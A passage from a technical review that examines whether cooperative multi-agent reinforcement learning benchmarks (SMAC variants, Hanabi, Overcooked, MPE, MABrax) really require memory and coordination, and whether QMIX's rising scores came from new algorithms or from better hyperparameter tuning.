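Ellis and colleagues then undid the changes one at a time and retrained MAPPO in the five-against-five battles. Without random starting positions, it won nearly every battle. Battles were also easier when teams had only one type of unit, but restoring the old sight and attack ranges made little difference. Most of the added difficulty therefore comes from the variety of battles.

Normal agents found SMACv2 much harder than SMAC. Win rates were very low when the enemy had extra units, especially in battles of 20 against 23. (Some of those battles may be unwinnable, so it isn't clear how far the scores could rise.)

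SMACv2 also separates algorithms more clearly. In Yu and colleagues' tests of MAGIC, QMIX won 92.4% of its battles on the old map 3s5z and MAGIC won 97.8%, a difference of about 5 points. On SMACv2's Protoss map with five units a side, QMIX won 36.8% (standard deviation 5.5) and MAGIC won 66.5% (standard deviation 3.6), a difference of about 30 points.

It is less clear whether the best scores have risen over time. *AgentMixer* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reported a median win rate of 68% for its own method and 51% for MAPPO on the same kind of Protoss battle. In Yu and colleagues' 2026 results, MAPPO's win rate was 47.5%. The experiments may have used different settings, so MAGIC isn't necessarily worse than AgentMixer, but the published numbers show no obvious progress in two years.

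Random battles also don't fix every problem with SMAC. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MRVF, a method meant to stop algorithms like QMIX from settling on inferior joint actions. On SMACv2, MRVF earned slightly more reward than QMIX but won about as many battles. The paper attributes the small difference to the reward, which SMACv2 inherited from SMAC and which QMIX can represent almost perfectly. SMACv2 is therefore a poor test for this weakness, which a game with three actions exposes immediately.

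The paper also argues that reward is a better measure than win rate, because the algorithms are trained to maximise reward. This makes sense for comparing how well the algorithms optimise, but not how well their agents fight, since agents can collect more reward without winning more battles.

### Noisy observations

*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) introduces MessySMAC, a benchmark that keeps the original SMAC maps but adds randomness, so researchers can compare results on the same map with and without it. In the main experiments, the measurements in an agent's observation change sign with a probability of 15%, so an enemy to the east can appear to be in the west. The agents also take 10 random steps before the episode officially starts, during which the enemy may attack them.

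The replay proof implies that only the second change, the random opening steps, can make observations necessary. Noise alone wouldn't hurt an open-loop policy, which ignores observations. The random steps put the agents in a different situation each time, so they need to observe it, and the noise then makes their observations harder to interpret.

Phan and colleagues trained each algorithm at least 20 times for 2 million steps. Win rates fell as either kind of randomness increased, and the ranking of the algorithms changed. MAPPO had the highest win rate on two of the six original maps, 90% on 2c_vs_64zg and 21% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. On the MessySMAC versions, it made notable progress only on 2c_vs_64zg, and Phan and colleagues' own method, AERIAL, came first on all six.

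AERIAL is based on QMIX, but during training it replaces the true state with all the agents' memories. Phan and colleagues explain why this could help with a classic problem called Dec-Tiger. Two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger. Each agent loses 1 point for listening, which correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. If both agents open the safe door they get 20 points, and if both open the tiger's door they lose 50.

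Suppose one agent has heard the tiger on the left and the other on the right. Their evidence cancels out, so opening a door together is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−50) = −15 points on average. Listening again is better because it loses them only 2 points in total. But a value function that is given the tiger's location will score opening the safe door at 20, which encourages the agents to open a door without knowing whether it is safe. In Phan and colleagues' experiments, algorithms that trained on the true state did this and averaged about −15 points, compared with about 0 for AERIAL and 4.8 for the best possible policy.

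Phan and colleagues suspect that training on the true state works well in SMAC partly because the maps have little randomness. If so, SMAC favoured a design less suited to noisy worlds, and researchers who tested only on SMAC had little chance of noticing.

### Always the same opponent

SMACv2 and MessySMAC vary how battles start, but the enemy still follows the same kind of script. Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024) report in *SMAC-Hard* that on most maps, the enemy units march towards the agents' starting point and each attacks the nearest agent it can see. Agents can learn to exploit this predictable behaviour. Ellis and colleagues noticed that even in SMACv2, agents can lure the enemy out of position because it chases them so aggressively.

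SMAC-HARD lets researchers write other scripts for the enemy, choose between them at random, or have a second learning team control the enemy units. Choosing a script at random works like the coin toss in the foraging example. The agents don't know before the battle which enemy they face, so replaying the same actions will fail if different enemies require different responses.

The benchmark also tests agents against scripts absent from training. Deng and colleagues report that edited and mixed opponents are considerably harder for current algorithms to beat, and that learned policies transfer poorly to new opponents. A high win rate in SMAC may therefore partly reflect how well agents learned the weaknesses of one script.

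Researchers were using SMAC-HARD in 2026. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes mixed-opponent versions of three SMAC maps. One is 2s3z, where open-loop MAPPO had matched normal MAPPO. *SLICR* (2026) adds enemy teams trained with QMIX and two related algorithms, and reserves some opponents for testing.

### Information that only a teammate has

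In the foraging example with the coin toss, both agents can see the item, so each can work out on its own what to do. If only A can see it and the agents have two steps, B has to guess. With three steps, B can wait and watch which way A goes on the first, follow A on the second, and lift on the third. The agents then need to coordinate, because B depends on information that only A has.

Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful when one agent observes something that matters for another agent's present or future actions, and the other agent neither knows it nor can infer it from its own observation. Information that is irrelevant to the task doesn't count, and neither does information that nobody can discover, because no team could use it.

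By this definition, SMAC hides very little from its agents. They can see farther than they can shoot, and the two armies start close together, so an agent can do well by moving into range and attacking whatever it sees.

SMACv2's random battles don't necessarily change this. Li, Zhao and colleagues trained a version of MAPPO on SMACv2 whose agents could see the full state even while fighting. If agents needed information that only their teammates had, this version should have won more often. It did about as well as agents with partial views, and Li and colleagues concluded that global information isn't important for learning in SMACv2.

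Another possible explanation is that the agents had useful extra information but didn't learn to use it. The other methods in the same paper provide some evidence. MAT-Dec, which gives each agent its teammates' observations during battle, had an average win rate of 45% over six maps, compared with 42% for MAPPO. AgentMixer, whose agents have only partial views, averaged 59%. So a better algorithm helped much more than extra information did, although these methods differ in other ways too. *GlobeDiff* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested its method for inferring the full state on special partially observable versions of SMAC and SMACv2, apparently because the standard versions hide too little.

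Ellis and colleagues had anticipated this problem and added a harder version called the extended partial observability challenge. The first agent to spot an enemy can see it normally. Each other agent gets one random draw, with probability p of being able to see that enemy too. If the draw fails, the enemy stays invisible to that agent even at close range. If the first agent dies, the next one to come within sight of the enemy can see it, and the rest draw again. Ellis and colleagues recommend p = 0, so that agents must learn about most enemies from how their teammates behave.

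They also removed the list of available actions, which would have shown agents which invisible enemies they could attack, and set six agents against five enemies. With p = 1, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some maps. With p = 0, they struggled to reach even modest win rates, and they did hardly better with p = 0.5. QMIX's win rate generally fell less than MAPPO's.

Li, Zhao and colleagues made their comparison on standard SMACv2, and their finding therefore probably doesn't hold for the extended challenge. There, an agent with the full state knows at least as much as one with p = 1, so if it learned to use that information, it should do far better than an agent with p = 0.

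But the low scores at p = 0 don't necessarily mean that the algorithms are bad at communicating. An agent may not be able to tell from its teammates' movements where an invisible enemy is, or may find out too late to help. It is hard to know how much a better algorithm could improve these scores without an estimate of the best score any team could achieve with the same limited views.

The result also depends on the setup. When Ellis and colleagues kept the list of available actions and used five agents against five enemies, changing p from 1 to 0 made little difference to how often the agents won. Agents could lose sight of most enemies and still win because they could tell from the list which ones they could shoot. The open-loop agents on the original SMAC maps had the same kind of list, so it probably helped them too.

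## Whether the tasks require memory and coordination

The open-loop experiments tested whether agents need their observations, but not whether they need to remember earlier observations or respond to their teammates. A Dec-POMDP is hard in theory because it requires both skills. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) studied them in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, first in a small game of their own and then in three existing benchmarks.

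### The Prediction Game

At every step of the Prediction Game, four agents each choose one of four actions and guess what the other three are choosing. Each agent sees only what its two neighbours did on the previous step. The agents share a reward for accurate guesses.

Tessera and colleagues trained teams with IPPO, with and without memory, using ten seeds. They also trained blind agents, which received no information, not even the time step or their own last action. A blind agent without memory receives the same input at every step, so it can only choose each action with a fixed probability.

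| Score | Recurrent | Feed-forward | Recurrent, blind | Feed-forward, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team that trained together | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
| Two members replaced | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

Blind agents did nearly as well as the others because the game has an easy solution. If each agent sticks to one action, its teammates can learn that action and guess it correctly without looking. The agents settled into fixed patterns, and those that could see made little use of what they saw.

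These habits stopped working when the researchers replaced two of the four agents with programs that followed their own patterns. An agent that kept guessing as before would be right about its remaining teammate and have a one-in-four chance with each program, so it would get (1 + ¼ + ¼)/3, or half, of its guesses right on average. Scores fell by 49% to 58%, so even the agents that could see and remember apparently gained nothing from watching the programs.

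The researchers then trained new agents alongside two such programs from the start. Each program repeats an action for a set number of steps, then moves on to the next. With the actions numbered 0 to 3, program i plays

(i + ⌊t/kᵢ⌋ + φᵢ) mod 4

at step t, where kᵢ is the number of repeats and φᵢ is a starting point drawn at random for each episode. A fixed habit can't predict this. Recurrent agents learned to work out the cycles, feed-forward agents did worse, and blind agents failed.

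Tessera and colleagues conclude that the algorithms can learn to observe and remember, but that benchmarks often don't require them to. The game supports the first claim but can't support the second, because they designed it to have a shortcut. A fixed habit is a good solution for agents that will always work together, but it becomes a problem when researchers take the high score as evidence that agents can model their teammates.

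### Hanabi and shared robot bodies

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Researchers often use it to test whether agents can work out why a teammate gave a particular hint. In two-player games, feed-forward agents, which have no memory of earlier steps, scored almost as well as recurrent ones after 10 billion steps of training, although one would expect memory to matter. Tessera and colleagues note that the agents could see the whole discard pile, so they didn't have to remember which cards had gone.

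MABrax is a faster version of Peng and colleagues' tasks, in which several agents share control of one simulated robot. Feed-forward agents beat recurrent ones, probably because a joint's current angle and speed determine what it should do next. On some robots, even blind agents achieved non-trivial scores. They had less information than the open-loop agents in StarCraft, which knew the time step.

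The third benchmark was a SMACv2-style battle in SMAX with five units a side. Recurrent agents did much better there, making it the only one of the three benchmarks where memory clearly helped.

### Five measures

The same group then carried out a larger audit. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, trained IPPO and MAPPO, each with and without memory, on 37 scenarios. They used ten seeds and tuned the settings for each scenario. (In the original Overcooked they used only IPPO, because each agent already sees everything.)

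Their first measure compares scores, and the other four use information theory. The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about X, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional mutual information

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

is how much learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. Below, A is an agent's action, O its current observation, M its memory, and τ its history of observations and actions up to the previous step.

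- The memory gap, J(recurrent) − J(feed-forward), is the difference in average reward per test episode.
- History–action relevance, I(M; A | O), is how much an agent's memory reveals about its action beyond what its current observation reveals.
- Private information flow, I(τᵢ, Oᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ), is how much agent i's history and observation reveal about agent j's action, beyond what j's own reveal.
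- Action coupling, I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ), is how much one agent's action reveals about another's in the same step, given what both can see.
- Directed action information, (1/T) Σ I(τᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ), is how much i's past reveals about j's next action beyond j's own past, averaged over the T steps of an episode.

The researchers divide each information measure by the uncertainty about the action that the information could have removed, giving a fraction between 0 and 1.

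The earlier foraging example shows how the last measure works. In the three-step version where only A can see the food, B waits, follows A and then lifts. B's second action is equally likely to be up or down given only its own past, so the uncertainty is 1 bit, and knowing A's past removes all of it. B's other two actions are certain, so the average reduction is a third of a bit per step, or 100% of the available uncertainty.

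To test the memory gap, the researchers pair runs with the same seed and apply a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the recurrent policies' advantages outweigh their disadvantages by more than chance would explain. They count memory as useful if the result is significant at the 5% level and history–action relevance is present.

Information measures estimated from limited data can be positive even when the quantities are unrelated, so the researchers shuffle each agent's actions within each episode and recalculate the measures. Shuffling preserves how often an agent takes each action but breaks the link between those actions and everything else. The researchers count a property as present if the real value exceeds the average shuffled value. For each scenario, they take the highest value among the agents, then the highest of those among the training set-ups.

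Tessera and colleagues call this rule conservative, but that is true only of their conclusions that a property is absent. Even if a property were absent, a noisy estimate would beat the shuffled average about half the time. With four independent training set-ups, at least one would beat it about 94% of the time.

### Results of the audit

The table shows how many scenarios had each property. OvercookedV2 is a redesign of Overcooked that hides information from the cooks.

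| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory raised scores | Private information flow | Action coupling | Directed action information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, SMAC-style maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MABrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
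| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Memory raised scores in 16 of the 37 scenarios. If it had never helped, a 5% significance threshold would have produced about two false positives, so chance can't explain 16. The second condition, history–action relevance, was met in all 37 scenarios, so the memory column depends only on the scores.

MPE was the only benchmark in which every scenario had all the properties. This is surprising because Pshenitsyn and colleagues had listed it among the worlds whose tasks are too simple. But the audit covered only three MPE tasks, which makes a perfect result more likely by chance. If each scenario had an independent 70% chance of having all the properties, all three scenarios in a group would have them 34% of the time, compared with 2% for a group of eleven.

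The three MPE tasks make different demands. In Speaker-Listener, the listener learns about its target only through a narrow message channel. Memory raised the reward by 14.8 points in this task, and directed action information was higher than in the other two. In Simple Reference, each agent knows the other's goal and can communicate it through a wider channel at every step. Memory raised the reward by 6.5 points, and agents relied on their history less than in the other tasks.

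Agents in Simple Spread can't send messages, and giving them memory added 2.5 points. They can see where their teammates are, but current positions don't show where those teammates are heading. Remembering earlier positions would help an agent avoid going to the same landmark as a teammate.

Some of the other positive verdicts depend on very small values. For example, all five original Overcooked layouts count as having action coupling, but knowing one agent's action reduced uncertainty about the other's by only about 1 or 2%. Readers who see only the table could easily assume that the agents coordinate much more closely.

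### Counting steps in SMAX

Memory raised scores on all nine SMAC-style maps in SMAX. The open-loop agents' wins in SMAC need not conflict with this result, because those agents were given the time step. Rutherford and colleagues list no time step among the SMAX observations, which include health, positions, unit types, weapon cooldowns and previous actions. A recurrent agent can still track the time by counting steps, which a feed-forward agent can't do.

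The SMAC-style maps in SMAX have fixed starting positions, so an agent that knows it is on step 12 may also know roughly where the enemy is. Memory could then help by letting the agent count steps and replay a learned sequence of actions, without remembering anything about the battle.

The sizes of the gains fit this explanation. The median gain in reward was 1.24 on 2s3z and 1.17 on 3s5z, two maps where open-loop MAPPO had matched normal MAPPO in SMAC. It was only 0.36 on 5m_vs_6m, 0.34 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 0.17 on 6h_vs_8z, the three maps where open-loop agents had failed. However, those three maps are also harder, so memory may have had less chance to help. SMAX is also a different game from SMAC.

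Counting steps is a less convincing explanation on the SMACv2-style maps, where the teams and starting positions are random. Memory still added 0.46 with five units a side, 0.40 with ten and 0.21 with twenty. The agents may be remembering enemies that have moved out of sight. Giving the feed-forward agents the time step and seeing how much of the gap disappears would be a simple test of both explanations.

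### Problems with the measures

The measures describe the policies that IPPO and MAPPO learned, and a different algorithm might learn to use memory where these didn't. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that in Hanabi the two algorithms failed to use their recurrent networks. The memory gap can't distinguish a failure to use memory from a task that doesn't need it.

One way to separate them is to add a third agent that sees more of the hidden state. If it does no better than the feed-forward agent, the missing information probably doesn't matter. If it does much better but the recurrent agent doesn't, the recurrent agent has probably failed to learn. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) uses such comparisons to choose single-agent tasks where memory can help.

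Dependence between agents also doesn't prove that one influences the other. If two recurrent agents count steps and replay memorised sequences, their actions will be statistically dependent, even if removing one agent wouldn't change what the other does. The researchers describe directed action information as a sign of "genuine causal influence" in one place, but later caution that their measures show only statistical dependence. Showing influence would require an intervention, such as changing one agent's action and observing the other's response.

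A more basic problem with private information flow is that its exact value is always zero in a decentralised team. Each agent chooses its action using only its own history and chance, so once that whole history is known, information from a teammate can't improve a prediction of the action. In the foraging example, B's current observation already shows which way A went, so the private information flow from A to B is zero even though B depends entirely on what A saw.

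History–action relevance should be zero for feed-forward policies, because they can't use earlier observations. But on MABrax's four-agent Ant robot, the estimate was 46% for feed-forward IPPO and 2% for recurrent IPPO.

These positive values must come from approximations. The researchers' estimator compares similar situations instead of identical ones, so it doesn't fully account for what an agent's own observation reveals about its action. Earlier observations or a teammate's data can then seem to add information about that action. Shuffling doesn't correct this error, because it also removes the link between the agent's action and its current observation. Tessera and colleagues warn that their estimators are biased and that borderline cases need caution. The problem affects the private information column most, and doesn't affect the memory column because that column depends on scores.

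### Overcooked with hidden recipes

In the original Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so neither needs to tell the other what it sees. Researchers nevertheless used it widely to test whether agents can work with unfamiliar partners, including people. The usual test is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) asked why agents so often failed this test.

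A pair of agents can fail because they follow incompatible conventions, or because one does something harmless that the other has never seen. A toy game shows the second problem. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any of several buttons, which lights a bulb. Bob can always identify the animal by whether the bulb's number is odd or even, so the players don't need to agree on a convention. Agents trained together still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned to read only the bulbs that its own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

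The researchers suspected a similar problem in Overcooked. They let agents from different training runs play together, saved every tenth state, and started new training episodes from those states. The agents still trained only with their own partners. The gap between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners fell from 61 points to 8 in the Forced Coordination kitchen, from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit, and from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring.

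Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the failures come from unfamiliar states rather than real coordination problems. This conclusion is convincing for Forced Coordination but less so for Coordination Ring, where 60% of the gap remained.

OvercookedV2 gives the cooks something to communicate. Each cook sees only the area around it, and the game picks a recipe at random for each episode. In the new layouts, the indicator that displays the recipe may be visible to only one cook, who has to let the other know what to make. In some kitchens, that cook can press a button that reveals the recipe to both, but pressing it lowers the reward. In others, the cooks have to infer the recipe from whether a delivery succeeded or from which ingredients a partner puts in the pot.

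The audit found private information flow in one of the five original layouts and nine of the eleven in OvercookedV2, which Tessera and colleagues take as evidence that the measure works. But the measure's exact value should be zero in both versions, so the difference probably comes from what the agents can see. In the original game, an agent can already see everything in its teammate's observation, so that observation adds little even to an imprecise estimate. In OvercookedV2, the agents see different things. The measure may therefore detect that information is divided between the agents, but not that they successfully share it.

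The redesign didn't make memory useful, at least for teams that trained together. Recurrent agents had lower median scores than feed-forward ones in nine of the eleven layouts. One possible reason is that agents can store information in the kitchen itself. Gessler and colleagues saw trained agents place an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal, which a partner can read without memory as long as the ingredient stays there.

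### Unfamiliar partners

A signal like this works only if the partner knows what it means. When Gessler and colleagues paired agents from different runs, some stopped moving and others kept delivering the wrong dish. In one kitchen, the score fell from 154 with a familiar partner to −55 with an unfamiliar one, because wrong deliveries lose points. Four methods, including one that adds saved states and one that trains against a population of partners, all left large gaps between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners.

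How brittle a convention is also depends on how the agents train. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of three actions, once. They get 2 points if both choose the first action or both choose the second, lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and get 1 if either chooses the third.

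A team that trains together will learn to match on the first or second action. Players from different teams are as likely to clash as to match, so they average 0 points and would do better with the third action.

PPO usually includes a bonus for keeping choices random, and the bonus's weight is called the entropy coefficient. With a large bonus, an agent has to allow for its partner taking any action. If the partner chooses all three actions equally often, the first action is worth (2 − 2 + 1)/3 = 1/3 of a point on average, and the third is worth 1. The agents then learn to prefer the third action in every training run. After training, they stop choosing at random and always take their preferred action.

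This worked very well in Hanabi. Forkel and colleagues trained recurrent IPPO agents with a coefficient of 0.01, then raised it to 0.05, or to 0.08 for five players.

| Players | Low coefficient, familiar partners | Low coefficient, unfamiliar partners | High coefficient, familiar partners | High coefficient, unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
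| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

A benchmark that reported only scores with familiar partners would rank the low coefficient above the high one in every row. The high coefficient doesn't always work, though. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could hardly learn to play.

In these experiments, feed-forward agents needed a much higher coefficient than recurrent ones before agents from different runs could play together. Forkel and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory has trouble interpreting its partner's actions and must rely on very specialised conventions. In the earlier work on memory in Hanabi, Tessera and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.01 and tested agents only with the partners they had trained with. Memory may therefore add little to Hanabi scores when agents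 play with familiar partners but still matter with unfamiliar ones.

High cross-play scores don't guarantee that agents can play with people. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) paired two-player Hanabi agents with bots trained on records of human games. IPPO agents with a high coefficient averaged 24.43 with each other but only 11.64 with these bots, slightly below the 13.60 averaged by agents with a low coefficient. Agents from separate training runs had evidently learned the same conventions, which differed from those people use.

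Chirra and colleagues also asked coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs, to write a policy as computer code. Each agent had two hours and could test its program only by pairing it with copies of itself. The program could be designed to remember information from earlier steps. The table compares the results in OvercookedV2. The third column gives the best cross-play score among the four methods that Gessler and colleagues tested, and the last two columns give results for programs written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

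| Layout | PPO, familiar partner | PPO, unfamiliar partner | Best earlier method, unfamiliar partner | Fable 5.1, own copy | Fable 5.1, unfamiliar partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 200 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 | 40 | 62 | 212 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 | 46 | 134 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | 6 | 158 | 130 |
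| Test Time Simple | 145 | −81 | 6 | 174 | 172 |
| Test Time Wide | 194 | −30 | 23 | 231 | 218 |

In the two Test Time layouts, partners who haven't trained together must agree on signals during the game. Gessler and colleagues had expected this to require new learning algorithms. Chirra and colleagues found that some of the programs the models wrote signal an intended convention, notice when the partner departs from it, and try another. Memory and adaptation are therefore useful in these layouts, but agents that train together can do without them by settling on their signals in advance.

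Separate runs of one language model share everything it learned before the experiment, which probably helped them choose compatible conventions for their programs. But programs by different models also worked together better than the earlier methods had. Remembering the benchmark is unlikely to explain the whole result either. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six layouts, yet its programs beat all four earlier methods in every one, and the models also did well in two new kitchens.

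Hanabi was harder for the coding agents. Without instructions about human conventions, their programs averaged between 18.7 and 19.5 with unfamiliar partners, about five points below recurrent IPPO with a high coefficient. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is difficult to write code that keeps updating its beliefs over a long history of play, which recurrent networks can learn to do. Feed-forward networks succeeded without keeping any history, but they played with partners they had trained with, and could replace memory with conventions that only those partners understood.

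## Whether rising scores came from new algorithms or better tuning

In 2019, QMIX won no battles on three of SMAC's super-hard maps: corridor, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 6h_vs_8z. Two years later, several algorithms, including QMIX, were winning most of their battles on all three. Researchers had meanwhile proposed a series of successors, each of which beat QMIX in its designers' own tests, but these new algorithms don't explain why QMIX itself improved.

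### Retuning QMIX

Hu and colleagues kept QMIX's design and changed only its settings, searching for the best combination on each of 15 maps. The table shows the best median win rate before and after tuning on the seven maps that were labeled super-hard or where QMIX had the most room to improve.

| Map | QMIX | QMIX tuned for the map |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | 0% | 100% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0% | 93% |
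| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3% | 93% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 56% | 100% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 84% | 100% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 84% | 90% |
| MMM2 | 98% | 100% |

QMIX already won at least 96% of its battles on the other eight maps. The average win rate over all 15 maps rose from 75% to 98%.

Hu and colleagues replaced the RMSProp optimizer with Adam, which also uses momentum, so each adjustment to the network carries over part of the previous ones. They report that the switch increased the win rate on corridor by 100%.

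They also changed how QMIX estimates future reward. The simplest method adds the next reward to the network's estimate for the state that follows, but early in training that estimate is badly wrong. Counting real rewards over several steps before adding an estimate relies less on the network, but the total varies more with chance. Q(λ) averages the results for every number of steps n, with weights proportional to λⁿ⁻¹, so λ = 0 uses only one step. Setting λ to 0.6 worked on most maps and 0.3 was better on 6h_vs_8z, while 0.9 made QMIX worse.

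Other gains came from larger networks and longer exploration. Widening the network's layers from 64 units to 256 raised the win rate on 3s5z_vs_3s6z by 18%. QMIX's agents begin by acting at random, and the share of random actions gradually falls to 5%. When Hu and colleagues spread this decline over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000, the win rate rose by 38% on 6h_vs_8z and 23% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, but training collapsed when they spread it over a million.

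These are real improvements, since a team that wins every battle on the corridor map is better than one that wins none. But if researchers compare a new algorithm on good settings with QMIX on old ones, they can't tell how much of the gain comes from the algorithm.

Tuning for each map is also a form of overfitting, because researchers choose the settings by the same score they then report. The values Hu and colleagues list for QMIX allow 576 combinations, and some will look good by luck. Suppose ten combinations are equally good, with an average win rate of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 points between runs. If a researcher runs each one once and reports the best, the reported win rate will average about 85%. Fresh runs with the chosen settings would remove this bias, though the settings might still suit only that map. This kind of luck can't explain a rise from 0% to 100%, but it could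 easily explain the rise from 84% to 90% on 5m_vs_6m.

### QMIX against its successors

To compare algorithms, Hu and colleagues searched for one general set of settings for each, using the maps 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. They then tested the algorithms on nine hard or super-hard maps and, for most methods, a predator-prey task. They still allowed longer exploration on 6h_vs_8z. Qatten, QPLEX and WQMIX were designed to improve on QMIX, and VDN is older and simpler than QMIX. The last column is calculated from the published results.

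| Method | Average score | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | Average of the other eight maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 94.9% | 75% | 96.8% |
| Qatten | 92.7% | 62% | 96.5% |
| QPLEX | 92.5% | 68% | 94.9% |
| VDN | 91.2% | 43% | 96.4% |
| WQMIX | 90.5% | 56% | 94.0% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that QMIX outperforms all its variants, but most of its lead comes from 3s5z_vs_3s6z, one of the two maps used for tuning. On the other eight maps, QMIX, Qatten and VDN are within half a point of each other. With five runs per method, it is safer to conclude that QMIX's successors showed no advantage over it once all the methods were well tuned.

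Equal treatment can also put an algorithm at a disadvantage. LICA, another successor, averaged only 29.2%, but Hu and colleagues had shrunk one of its networks to about 1/76 of its original size to make it comparable with the others. They also trained LICA for 10 million steps instead of the 64 million its designers had used. Their result is a poor guide to how well LICA works as designed.

### A conflict that QMIX cannot represent

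QPLEX, WQMIX and LICA all relax or remove QMIX's monotonicity constraint, the rule that the team's estimate never falls when one agent's score rises. The one-step game with three actions shows why someone might do this. The team's payoffs are as follows.

| | Partner's action 1 | Partner's action 2 | Partner's action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 12 | −12 | −12 |
| Action 2 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 3 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

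Let Q₁(a) be the first agent's score for action a, Q₂(b) the partner's score for action b, and f the mixing function, so that the team's estimate is f(Q₁(a), Q₂(b)). If the estimates are correct when the partner chooses action 1, then

f(Q₁(1), Q₂(1)) = 12 > −12 = f(Q₁(2), Q₂(1)).

Since f never falls when Q₁ rises, this requires Q₁(1) > Q₁(2). If the estimates are also correct when the partner chooses action 2, then

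f(Q₁(1), Q₂(2)) = −12 < 0 = f(Q₁(2), Q₂(2)),

which requires Q₁(1) < Q₁(2). Both can't be true, so QMIX has to get some of the payoffs wrong.

QMIX could still choose the right actions, because an estimate of 12 for the best pair and −6 for every other pair would satisfy the constraint. Whether it learns something like this depends on which pairs it sees in training. If the partner chooses action 1 with probability p, then action 1 earns 12p − 12(1 − p) = 24p − 12 on average, and the other actions earn −12p. Action 1 is therefore better only if p is above 1/3. Agents that start by choosing at random choose it exactly a third of the time, so small chance variations can make the other actions look better. Once both agents prefer other actions and explore only 5% of the time, p is about 1.7%. Action 1 then earns −11.6 on average and the others earn −0.2, so neither agent has an incentive to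 return to it.

Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained QMIX on this game in *Beyond Monotonicity*. QMIX estimated a payoff of −12 for the pair of actions worth 12, and its agents chose a pair worth 0. A version without the monotonicity constraint learned all nine payoffs correctly.

The size of the penalty matters as much as the conflict. In 2021, Hu and colleagues replaced every −12 with −0.5. QMIX still couldn't represent the payoffs, but it learned 12 for the best pair of actions and −0.3 for every other pair, so it chose correctly. With the smaller penalty, action 1 is the better choice once the partner chooses it about 4% of the time.

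*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a longer task in which eight agents hunt prey. At least two agents have to make each capture together, and the paper varies the penalty for trying alone. When the penalty was 0, every method did well. As the penalty grew, the earlier methods learned to avoid capturing at all and earned about 0. WQMIX still worked with a moderate penalty, but only the paper's own method, MRVF, did well at −5.

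In the same experiments on SMAC, however, QMIX was best or nearly best on three maps and WQMIX on one. The paper describes SMAC as nearly monotonic, because what one agent does in a single step has little effect on a battle. If so, an algorithm that relaxes the monotonicity constraint has little to gain there, and may score lower because it is harder to train. A researcher who tested only on SMAC could reasonably conclude that WQMIX was a step backwards, because the problem it solves rarely occurs in that benchmark.

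### Whether the constraint is useful

Hu and colleagues go further and argue that the constraint helps. Their best evidence comes from two algorithms, RIIT and VMIX, that have separate policies for choosing actions and so don't need the constraint to find the best joint action. Both learned less efficiently without it on the SMAC maps they tested. Removing it also hurt RIIT in a continuous predator-prey game. This evidence is stronger than the ranking of QMIX and its successors because each comparison changes only the constraint.

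They explain the benefit of the monotonicity constraint by calling SMAC purely cooperative, meaning roughly that raising one agent's value never lowers another's. Rewards for damage can go to the agents that caused it, rewards for kills to the agents nearby, and rewards for victory to everyone. A monotonic function can then represent the team's value, and the constraint reduces the search by excluding functions the algorithm doesn't need. It halves the range of each weight in the mixing network, which for N weights leaves (1/2)ᴺ of the original possibilities.

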